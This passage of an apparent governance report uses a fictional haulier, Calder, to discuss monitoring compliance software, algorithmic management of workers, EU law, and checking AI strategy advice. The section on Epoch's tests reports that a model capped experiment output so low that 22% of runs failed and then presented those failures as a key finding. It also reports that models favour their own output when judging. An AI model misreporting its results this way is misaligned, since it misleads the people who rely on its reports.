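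Every year by 15 April, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complies, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*). If the board certifies, each director signs. The signatories confirm, among other things, that they have reviewed the relevant documents, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2016). The first draft of the rule would have prevented firms from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false alarms, WilmerHale notes, but the final version gives them some flexibility. This concession was reasonable, because a firm that can never raise a threshold may get more alerts than its staff can read. However, the added flexibility makes threshold testing more important.

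The certificate gives a named person a strong reason to ask for test results, but it does not make that person independent. At Standard Chartered, the unit that owned the tools signed the certificate, so much depended on whether the board examined the evidence before endorsing it.

### Coinbase Europe

Coinbase Europe, a Dublin company that gives customers access to the Coinbase group's cryptocurrency trading platform, had a system with 21 rules for flagging transactions. Five of them checked the blockchain addresses in a transaction, which are similar to account numbers, against lists of addresses linked to serious crime. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), three configuration faults stopped these five rules from working fully. Banking Dive reported that one effect was that the software overlooked addresses containing special characters such as "&".

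Between April 2021 and April 2022, the system that monitored Coinbase Europe's transactions failed to monitor 30.4 million of them properly. They were worth about €176 billion and made up 31% of the company's transactions. Coinbase Europe had outsourced the monitoring to an American sister company, Coinbase Inc., but remained legally responsible for it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The faults begin |
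| August 2021 | Coinbase Inc. finds the first fault and corrects it within weeks |
| April 2022 | An outside reviewer's validation exercise reveals the other two, which Coinbase Inc. corrects that month |
| August 2022 | Coinbase Inc. finishes rescreening and has 184,790 transactions to review |
| February 2023 | Coinbase Inc. sends Coinbase Europe a document describing the problem |
| May 2023 | The review begins, and Coinbase Europe's senior managers ask about the effect on their company |
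| October 2023 | The board learns of the problem |
| November 2023 | The Central Bank learns of it |
| March 2025 | The review ends |

The late review led to 2,708 reports to the authorities about suspected crimes, including drug trafficking, ransomware and child sexual abuse material. The Central Bank could not say whether any of the transactions resulted in a crime. It set a fine of €30.7 million, reduced to €21.5 million for settling, and treated the firm's delay in informing it as an aggravating factor. The High Court confirmed the fine in January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *High Court confirms Central Bank’s €21.5m fine against crypto services firm* (2026).

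The usual figures would not have revealed the fault. A surge in customers had already created a backlog of alerts, and managers repeatedly updated the board on it without mentioning the broken rules. In 2023 the company filed more suspicious transaction reports than any other firm in Ireland, which a director could have taken as a reassuring sign of good monitoring.

Random sampling would probably have failed as well. If each of the 2,708 reports concerned one transaction, only about one in 11,000 of the affected transactions was reportable, and a sample of 400 would have had less than a 4% chance of including one. A much easier test was to send invented transactions through the system from addresses on the high-risk lists, including addresses with special characters, and check whether each raised an alert. The rules that failed were simple list comparisons, which the 2026 US guidance might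 not cover.

Coinbase Europe had the legal duty to monitor transactions but did not know that anything was wrong, even after the faults were found. The records and the engineers were at Coinbase Inc. A contract for outsourced monitoring should therefore require the supplier to report any fault, and the number of the customer's transactions it affected, within days.

### What US prosecutors ask

Federal prosecutors who investigate a company consider whether it had a serious compliance programme. Since 2017 they have used the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, and their assessment can influence whether they bring charges and what penalty they seek. The department added questions about AI on 23 September 2024. The revision covers how companies assess and manage AI risks and whether they give compliance enough resources, as the law firm Covington (2024) explains.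 Prosecutors also look at whether compliance staff and their tools have adequate access to data, according to Morrison Foerster.

The questions cover AI in the compliance programme as well as in the rest of the business. Prosecutors ask whether the company has controls to check that the AI is reliable and that staff use it only as intended. They also ask what standard of human decision-making the company compares the AI with. Calder could answer the last question only if it had measured how many false claims its officers find without the software.

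On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) issued further guidance for assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo calls for rigorous internal controls to ensure that AI works as planned, and for companies to find and fix problems quickly. The department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Its prosecutors will therefore examine a company's tests when they suspect a crime, but will not check beforehand whether it has done any.

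### Companies without a bank supervisor

A bank supervisor can demand improvements before anyone brings a case. New York's regulator examined Coinbase Inc. in 2020, found significant deficiencies and made it hire an independent consultant. In 2022 the regulator appointed a monitor to oversee the repairs, and in the 2023 settlement the company agreed to spend $50 million on compliance. But supervision has limits. The Irish regulator registered Coinbase Europe in December 2022 without knowing about the faults, because the company's own managers did not yet know about them.

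Calder has to obey laws on bribery and sanctions, but no bank examiner will ever inspect its misconduct-alert system. The first outsider to inspect it could be a prosecutor, or a lawyer for a driver whom Calder wrongly dismissed. If Calder had not tested the system by then, it would be too late to produce test records.

A modest version of the banks' approach would cost Calder little. Every quarter, an analyst from the data team could check that all expense claims and payments reached the system, and enter 20 invented claims that should each trigger a particular rule. The analyst could also give 200 real claims that raised no alerts to an experienced reviewer outside compliance, who would need about 33 hours to read them at ten minutes each. The finance director would receive the results and have to approve any threshold change, but somebody else would need to review the finance director's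 own expenses.

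## Monitoring the software that manages staff and shapes culture

Calder's misconduct-alert system flags a few claims and messages, but its staff-scoring tool gives every driver and warehouse worker a score every week. The scoring tool is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. People change how they work once they know what the software counts, so the tool could make a depot a worse place to work even if the data team calculated every score correctly. Checks on the tool therefore need to cover how it changes people's work as well as whether the scores are right.

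### How common it is

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) is the first representative comparison between countries. It is based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, asked about 15 kinds of tool, from shift planners to performance leaderboards. Not all of them use AI. The table shows the share of managers whose firms had each type.

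| Type of tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructs workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluates workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. The gap between American firms and those in Europe and Japan is widest for the most intrusive tools. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), 55% of US firms monitor the content or tone of conversations, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

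The OECD summary *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 60% of managers who used the tools thought their own decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Another 27% could not follow the software's logic, and the same share thought it did too little to protect workers' health. Almost 90% said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers. The survey did not test whether these safeguards worked, though guidelines evidently don't always settle who is accountable.

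Employees report much less algorithmic management than managers do. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), an EU agency's analysis of a 2024 survey, 19% of employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one set their working hours. The OECD's figures count firms and Eurofound's count employees, so a firm of 1,000 people that schedules 50 of them by software is an adopter in the OECD's figures, but only those 50 would report it in Eurofound's survey. Employees may also not know that software is managing them. The European Trade Union Confederation's reply to a European Commission consultation (ETUC, 2026) cites a Eurobarometer poll in which 62% were aware that their employer used digital technology to manage them. Only 18% had received a detailed explanation, and 6% had seen the results of the automated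 analysis.

### Working to the measure

Suppose Calder's tool scores drivers on parcels delivered per hour. A driver can raise their score by leaving heavy parcels for a colleague or skipping the morning tyre check, even though Calder delivers no more parcels and its lorries are less safe.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an ethnographic study of Amazon warehouses, describes how staff respond to tracking systems and productivity rates with "work games", small tricks that let them meet or get round the numbers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* describes a warehouse system that counts the seconds between scans and automatically issues a written warning once enough have built up. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they accepted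 rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. This evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation, so it shows that people adjust their work to what is measured, but not how much output or safety an employer loses.

The evidence that monitoring makes people less candid is weaker. According to CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), three-quarters of the online platform workers in a recent European survey reported constant time tracking, and two-thirds reported monitoring of their messages and screens. These figures show how many workers have reason to be careful about what they write, but not what they left out, and unsent messages are hard to count. A warehouse worker who thinks software monitors the team chat may well stop mentioning a faulty forklift there, but for now this is a reasonable conjecture.

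It is also unclear whether managers stop using their own judgement. CEC European Managers, an association of managers, warns that metrics narrow that judgement, but managers in the OECD survey said the tools gave them more autonomy. Neither is strong evidence, because the warning is an opinion and the survey relies on managers' own accounts, when people are poor judges of what influences them. In one of the hiring experiments described earlier, participants largely copied a moderate bias in the AI's advice. Calder could test its depot managers in the same way as its recruiters, by hiding the scores until the managers have written a sample of annual reviews.

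### Effects on wellbeing

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, give the best overall picture of electronic monitoring. One of them, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), found that monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, with correlations of around 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people, so the average effect is small, though it may be much larger for some people. Monitored employees also performed no better, although employers usually buy these tools to improve performance.

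Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored them openly and less invasively. Monitoring with no stated purpose was not associated with an increase in performance. Calder can act on this at little expense by telling drivers what the score is for and what it leaves out.

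Recent surveys have measured uses of software separately. In Eurofound's data, performance monitoring has the most consistent link with poor wellbeing. Among employees whose jobs already demand more than they have the resources to meet, those monitored by software report slightly more exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Automated task allocation did not make the strain worse, and automated scheduling may have eased it slightly. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), using a different survey of all 27 EU countries, found that workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, more difficulty taking breaks and more stress. These links were strongest where software directed how and how fast people worked, and outcomes tended to be worse for workers exposed to several practices at once.

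These surveys each capture a single point in time, so they can't establish cause. Employers may install monitoring where work is already intense, as it often is in transport. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) finds the harms almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe, with generally neutral results in Western countries. It attributes the difference to labour-market institutions, such as collective bargaining. That is plausible, but the countries also differ in other ways, including the work people do and their individual bargaining power.

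There is less evidence on turnover. Surveys of current employees miss those who have already left, possibly because of the software, so they may understate the harm. Employers have an advantage over researchers because they know who left, when, and what scores they had.

### Scheduling software and labour law

Several American cities require employers in sectors such as retail and fast food to publish schedules about two weeks ahead and to pay extra for late changes. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, examines what happens in practice when such rules are built into scheduling software. It draws on interviews with 38 people, including regulators, workers' advocates, defence lawyers, managers who write schedules, and workers.

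The study found difficulties at each stage. Institutional constraints make it hard to turn the law into code. Whether the software then helps a firm comply depends on how managers use it from day to day, and its records may not match what enforcement officials need. Using software to regulate also raises new concerns. The study's 38 interviews are enough to identify these problems but not to estimate how often they lead to violations.

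The records can be misleading. For example, a manager might phone a shop assistant at noon, ask them to stay until eight, and enter the change as the assistant's own request, which does not trigger extra pay. The software applies the law correctly to the false entry and reports full compliance. An inspector who reads only the report will find nothing wrong, so someone has to ask the assistant or compare the shifts with phone records. Calder faces the same problem if a depot manager records a skipped break as taken.

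### Who can check

HR is usually responsible for looking after staff and can see turnover, sickness and complaints. But HR is a first-line function and often chose the tool or relies on its scores, so it has a reason to explain away warning signs. It may also lack the skill to examine a formula. At Calder, the data team wrote the formula, so someone outside both departments should test it.

A works council is a body of elected employees with legal rights to information and consultation. Under the Dutch Works Councils Act, employers with at least 50 staff also need the council's consent to introduce or change a system that monitors attendance, behaviour or performance. If the employer goes ahead without consent, the council can declare the decision void, and the employer has to ask a court for permission. German works councils have a similar right. Calder's Rotterdam works council could refuse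 the staff-scoring tool until it has seen how the tool calculates scores. Calder's drivers in Manchester have no such veto unless their union has negotiated one.

Workers' representatives know things that no dashboard shows, such as which routes are impossible to finish on time. But they may lack the skill to question a model, and they can trade their consent for something else. An OECD experiment suggests that consulting them need not make a tool less useful. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, used a simulated system in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on designs that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Nobody ran these designs in a working factory, so the experiment shows only that participants expected the gains to last, although Aloisi and De Stefano (2026),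 in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite it as showing that consultation preserved them.

Safety bodies can also monitor this software through its effects on workers' health. EU law requires employers to assess and prevent health risks, including psychological ones, and labour inspectorates enforce this. British employers must also assess the risk of work-related stress. An inspector does not need to understand the code to ask whether a target of 20 deliveries an hour leaves time for a break. But inspectors tend to arrive after a complaint or an accident, and ETUC says inspectorates lack capacity.

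Boards have the broadest duty to monitor but see the least directly. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to larger companies listed in London, boards should assess and monitor culture and how it has become embedded in the company. Companies must follow the Code's provisions or explain why they have not. Its suggested channels for hearing from staff are a director drawn from the workforce, a workforce advisory panel or a designated non-executive director. It does not cover how boards should examine a scoring tool. If Calder were listed, a workforce panel could tell its board about skipped tyre checks, which would not appear in a report of average scores.

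### Indicators and what they can hide

No single figure measures culture, but an employer can follow several and compare them. Most already exist somewhere in its records.

| Indicator | What it may reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals per 100 staff | Scores that are wrong or that nobody can explain | Staff who are afraid to appeal or don't know they can |
| Score changes after disputes | Faults in the data or formula | Errors nobody disputed; managers who raise a score to end an argument |
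| Turnover by team | Pressure or distrust in one place | People who would leave if they could find other work |
| Staff surveys | Loss of trust, skipped breaks | The views of those who didn't answer or didn't dare to be frank |
| Near-miss reports | Safety problems that targets create | A fall can mean safer work or more silence |
| Agreement between scores and managers' reviews | Whether managers simply copy the score | Both may be accurate, or both wrong in the same way |

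Turnover figures for small teams can be misleading. Suppose 15% of Calder's staff leave each year. A team of 20 would lose three people on average, but it would have about a 7% chance of losing six or more even if nothing were wrong. Among 30 such teams, about two would reach six by chance. Calder should treat six departures as a reason to hold exit interviews rather than as proof that the score made people leave.

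Survey results have a similar weakness. If 60 of 100 people at a depot respond and 45 of them trust the score, the reported figure is 75%. Depending on what the other 40 think, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Breaking the answers down by team would show which teams distrust the score, but in a team of five it would also show who said what, and people would be more guarded in the next survey.

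Disputes are informative when somebody investigates them properly. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, described by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those people were later cleared. An employer with a similar result should suspend automatic sanctions at once. But many harmful outcomes never lead to a dispute. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a freelancer whose ranking slips may simply receive fewer invitations and have no decision to appeal. At Calder, a low-scoring driver might get the worst routes every week without any announced penalty. Calder can check for this by comparing the routes and overtime it gives to high-scoring and low-scoring drivers.

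The most useful step is to collect these figures before introducing the tool, and to start with only some depots. If near-miss reports halve at those depots and stay the same elsewhere, Calder has good reason to suspect that the score is discouraging people from reporting. If it installs the tool everywhere on the same day, it will struggle to separate the effect of the score from that of other changes, such as a hard winter.

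### The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Some vendors say their products can read stress or enthusiasm from a face or voice. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Calder could not use a camera in Rotterdam to score how cheerful warehouse staff look, but it could use one to detect a drowsy lorry driver, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

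The ban has a large gap because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. Sentiment analysis, which rates the mood of written text, uses only the words, so it falls outside the ban according to the Commission's guidelines. An employer may therefore still be able to score the tone of a worker's emails, subject to data protection law, even though the result may be no more reliable than the banned analysis of the worker's voice. Averaging scores across large groups is less intrusive than scoring individuals, but a team may still learn to write cheerful messages to raise the average. The ban does not apply to Calder's staff in Manchester, and the UK has no equivalent.

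### The Platform Work Directive

App-based couriers and drivers are due to get stronger rights than most employees. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app or website, and about 43 million people in the EU work this way. It forbids these companies to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, as Haász (2026) reports for the Hungarian news site 444. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this one is not limited to biometric data, so it also covers moods inferred from written messages.

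Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and how those systems judge their performance. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can ask for an explanation of a significant decision and for a person to review it, and the platform has two weeks to answer. It must also consult workers' representatives before it changes its systems, and evaluate the systems' effects with them at least every two years. For the technical skill that a works council often lacks, the representatives can call on an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay.

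A case from Italy shows why representatives need to see the rules as well as individual decisions. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to later shifts when they missed one, even if they had been ill or on strike. Each rider would have noticed only a worse choice of shifts, but someone who knew the rule could see that it punished all strikers.

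Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country passes a law, but other laws still apply. In August, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

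### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The directive does not protect Calder's employees, because Calder is not a platform. The AI Act treats many staff-management systems as high-risk, but it covers only AI. If Calder's tool just divides parcels by hours, it may fall outside the Act. Data protection law applies either way, but, as Aloisi and De Stefano argue, a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets.

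The European Commission plans to address such gaps in a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management. As of 5 December 2026 it had not published a proposal, although Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt one early that month. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), the Commission had still not confirmed in August whether it would propose one directive or several measures. Once there is a proposal, the European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, so new duties for employers are probably years away.

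ETUC wants stronger collective bargaining and a binding law that keeps humans in control of algorithmic management. *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's briefing for the European Parliament, reports that BusinessEurope, which represents employers, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine negotiations between employers and unions. The Parliament called for a directive in December 2025. Some proposals go beyond information and review. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) proposes prohibiting certain kinds of monitoring in specific contexts and requiring employers to show that any other monitoring is proportionate.

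The employers have a point about overlapping rules, since a company like Calder already has to work out which of three EU laws covers one spreadsheet of scores. The overlap is also a reason for one clear rule that applies whether or not the software counts as AI. Eurofound's results suggest this rule should be strictest on performance monitoring, because the evidence of harm from automated scheduling and task allocation is more mixed.

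## Checking AI advice behind strategic decisions

A driver can complain about an unfair score from Calder's staff-scoring tool, but nobody is likely to complain about the strategy chatbot. If it gives the board bad advice about expanding into Poland, shareholders could lose money and employees their jobs, yet neither group will see the board paper.

### How AI enters strategy

The chatbot can influence the Polish decision by forecasting demand for freight, summarising what rival hauliers have published about their plans, drafting the board paper and ranking the options in it. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, describe more ambitious uses. They asked GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, to work through standard strategy exercises, such as naming three events that could make business schools obsolete and planning a school's response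 to one of them. They judged most of the answers about as good as an MBA student's. They also suggest that managers could try out a product on hundreds of simulated customers.

These uses need different checks. Anyone can compare a summary with its sources as soon as it arrives, but a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. A ranking depends on its criteria, so the strategy director should choose them and test whether a small change in their weights reverses the order. Missing options are easiest to spot by comparing the draft with a list that someone made without the chatbot.

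### Why few rules require a check

A market forecast does not reject an applicant or refuse a customer, so nobody has an individual decision to challenge. AI advice also leaves little record, because the prompts may be stored only in one employee's account and the edited board paper doesn't show which sentences came from the chatbot or what sources it used. The directors vote on the paper, so the decision is formally theirs.

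There is a reasonable case for leaving companies to check this advice themselves, because a regulator knows less than Calder about Polish freight, and Calder bears the losses from its own mistakes. But a bad expansion may take five years to fail. Calder can learn from the failure only if it kept records when it made the decision, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast, the managers or the economy was the cause.

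### Directors who use AI themselves

A 2026 survey of 104 directors of US public companies found that 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, compared with 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board papers or meeting materials, according to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. Yet 54% said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI, and only 6% reported a formal board policy on it. At Calder, a director might read a chatbot's summary of a paper that another chatbot drafted, and either chatbot could leave out a warning.

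Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (July 2026) surveyed people who support boards, mostly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, at 92 public and 14 private companies. Of those at public companies, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work. About half (51%) said their company had no AI policy or guidance specific to the board. Only 8%, or about six of the 72 who answered, said the company expected directors to have a person review AI outputs or to check the outputs' sources or accuracy.

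The two surveys are compatible, since company secretaries often don't know what directors do at home. Both samples are small and may not represent American boards in general. The Diligent Institute, which helped run the survey of directors, belongs to a company that sells software to boards.

Directors may not know much about how their colleagues use AI. In the survey, 49% of respondents had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case of board materials being entered into an unapproved tool. Directors may use consumer tools only for general questions, or they may not hear about it when a colleague enters board materials.

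### Experiments with older models

Most experiments on AI and business judgement used weaker models than those now available. Csaszar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on ten real applications to a European startup accelerator, five of them successful. They gave the model each entrepreneur's description of a problem and had it write the rest of the business plan. 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated the AI's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them. The researchers had corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans, so such errors do not explain the gap.

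The AI's advantage came from comparisons with weaker applications. Its plans scored 0.29 standard deviations above those the accelerator had rejected and about the same as those it had accepted. The ratings also measure whether a plan appeals to investors, not whether the business would succeed. Likewise, a board can find a chatbot's strategy paper convincing even if the strategy would fail.

In a separate test, Csaszar and colleagues had the model score 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the human judges, who were venture capitalists and angel investors. Its scores matched this average more closely than individual judges' scores matched each other, partly because averaging removes some of the judges' inconsistency. Agreement with investors doesn't show that the model's scores were right.

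*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions by people and large language models with the actual results of 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so no person or model could have known the results. Each model ranked the projects by comparing them in pairs. The rankings by 346 managers and three investors with MBA training had correlations with the actual results of between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74.

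This is good evidence that even 2025 models could judge unfamiliar ventures better than most managers. But the managers tested came from an online panel and had no inside knowledge of the projects, whereas Calder's managers know their own customers and depots. Kickstarter campaigns also end within weeks, while a new depot has to survive years of changing conditions, which AI may handle badly. In an experiment at Cambridge's business school with 344 participants, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat human decision-makers on many business measures but coped poorly with unexpected events, according to heise online's *AI as boss*.

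*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecasting share returns extrapolated recent trends, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic and their confidence intervals too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, the models showed these biases even though they could explain them, and better prompts reduced the extrapolation only modestly.

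*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) is more favourable, finding that language models could beat the market and that their results improved when they had an explicit analytical structure and people repeatedly checked their work. If Polish freight volumes have risen for three years, Calder's chatbot may simply predict that they will keep rising, so the strategy director should ask what would make them fall.

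### Tests of current models

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested recent models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October 2026, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement.

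One of Astra's mistakes would be dangerous in a board paper. In a pilot experiment on other models, it capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Calder's chatbot might similarly report that Polish firms have no interest in Calder, when the company's online enquiry form rejects Polish phone numbers.

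Epoch tested six models in November, including two newer releases, and none met the standard it sets for employees on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it. The chatbot is therefore not a neutral judge if the strategy director proposes buying a local competitor and asks it to compare that idea with its own three options.

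Epoch's tasks come from a research group, so they are only indirect evidence about company strategy. But they suggest that open-ended work still needs checking, even as models improve.

### Keeping a decision log

Calder can check the chatbot's advice by keeping a log for each major board paper.

| Step | What goes in the log |
|---|---|
| Human forecast first | Before anyone opens the chatbot, three managers separately write down their forecasts and the options they would consider |
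| Prompt and sources | The exact prompts, the model's name and version, the documents it received and its full first draft |
| Independent counter-case | The best argument against the recommendation, by someone who has the sources but has not seen the draft |
| Later scoring | The date on which each forecast can be checked, and the name of the person who will check it |

Having managers write their forecasts before they see the chatbot's advice limits automation bias and shows how far the chatbot changed their minds. Their list of options also shows what the draft leaves out. If two managers wrote "buy a local competitor" and the draft does not mention it, the strategy director has to explain why.

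AI can help make the case against a plan. When Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to criticise a business school's plan, it produced 15 reasonable objections, and they point out that a model has no social inhibitions about contradicting a chief executive. But the chatbot that wrote the strategy paper should not judge whether the objections succeed. A different vendor's model is a better judge, although it may have been trained on much of the same material. For a decision as large as the one about Poland, a person should write the case against it.

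The strategy director has a stake in the results, so the company secretary should keep the log and someone in finance should score the forecasts. The whole procedure might take two or three working days, which is reasonable for a decision to enter a new country but excessive for a routine market summary.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures the error in a forecast that gives a probability. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

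Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose a manager estimates a 0.6 chance that freight between Rotterdam and Poland will grow by at least 5% next year, then raises the estimate to 0.8 after consulting the chatbot. If freight grows that much, the squared error falls from (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the squared error rises from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.8² = 0.64.

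The manager gains 0.12 by being right and loses 0.28 by being wrong, so the change improves the average score only if such events happen more than 70% of the time. One result is not enough to tell whether they do. The table shows the average scores if managers made the same change to 20 forecasts.

| Events that happened | Average score at 0.6 | Average score at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
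| 14 of 20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Even with 20 forecasts, luck can strongly affect the result. If the managers' first estimate of 0.6 was right, there would still be about a 13% chance that 15 or more of the events would happen, making the chatbot look helpful.

Calder makes perhaps two large strategic decisions a year, so it should break each into smaller forecasts that it can check within months. Some of these forecasts should concern events outside its control, such as freight volumes or a rival's new depot, because a forecast of Calder's own Polish revenue can't be checked if the board votes against entering Poland.

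### Whether Delaware law protects directors who rely on AI

If an expansion fails, shareholders may sue the directors who approved it. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law gives directors a defence that *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) calls a safe harbour. Directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The section also covers advice from anyone else the company chose with reasonable care, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) lists lawyers, economists and investment bankers among the experts directors commonly rely on.

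On a narrow reading, section 141(e) does not cover AI output, because a chatbot is not a person, has no professional standing to lose and cannot be questioned under oath. On that reading, a director who asked a chatbot about Poland at home and relied on the answer when voting would have no protection.

The broader reading depends on who gave the board the information, so a paper that the strategy director presents is an officer's report, whether the director prepared it with a spreadsheet or a chatbot. The vendor is also a company, which the law treats as a person, so it might count as a carefully chosen expert. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, discusses boards' use of AI systems in these terms and includes vendors among those directors may rely on. But it argues that reliance must be "systematic and informed", and that the law does not protect blind reliance.

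The broader reading is more convincing for a paper that an officer has checked and is prepared to defend than for the vendor, which sold a general-purpose tool and gave no opinion on Polish freight. Directors have little case law to guide them. In May 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported that no Delaware court had decided even a claim that a board breached its separate duty to oversee AI risk.

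Linford (2026) reports in *Delaware reimagines the company for an age of AI agents* that Delaware is considering a 30-month trial in which AI agents could run companies. If one of those companies sold advice, the adviser would legally be a company, and the objection that AI is not a person would be somewhat weaker. A board would still have to choose the adviser carefully.

Directors whom section 141(e) does not protect are not automatically liable. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, as the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, note that the rule does not protect fraud, self-dealing or gross negligence. A bad forecast alone therefore does not make directors liable, but approving a paper that nobody had checked could help a plaintiff argue gross negligence.

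A decision log would help directors show that they took care, but it could also reveal that they ignored a good case against the decision. The law firm Fenwick warns in *AI in the Boardroom* that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain records from AI tools, and advises boards to set rules on which tools directors use and how long records are kept. Calder would do better to keep a deliberate record of its checks than to leave only scattered chats. As a British company, it needs to consider section 141(e) only if it has a Delaware subsidiary, perhaps for its New York office.

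### When competitors get the same advice

Calder's competitors can subscribe to the same chatbot. Csaszar and colleagues warn that language models may reproduce conventional strategies because they learn from past data, although the researchers did not test this. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) offers weak evidence. It describes AI investors as following the consensus during market shocks, while two professional investors moved against it. One of the two is famous for beating the market 15 years in a row, so they are not typical of human investors.

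AI could also make strategies more varied. A company can easily ask for hundreds of ideas and use its own knowledge to pick an unusual one. The danger that companies will end up with similar strategies is greatest when they ask a general question and accept the first answer.

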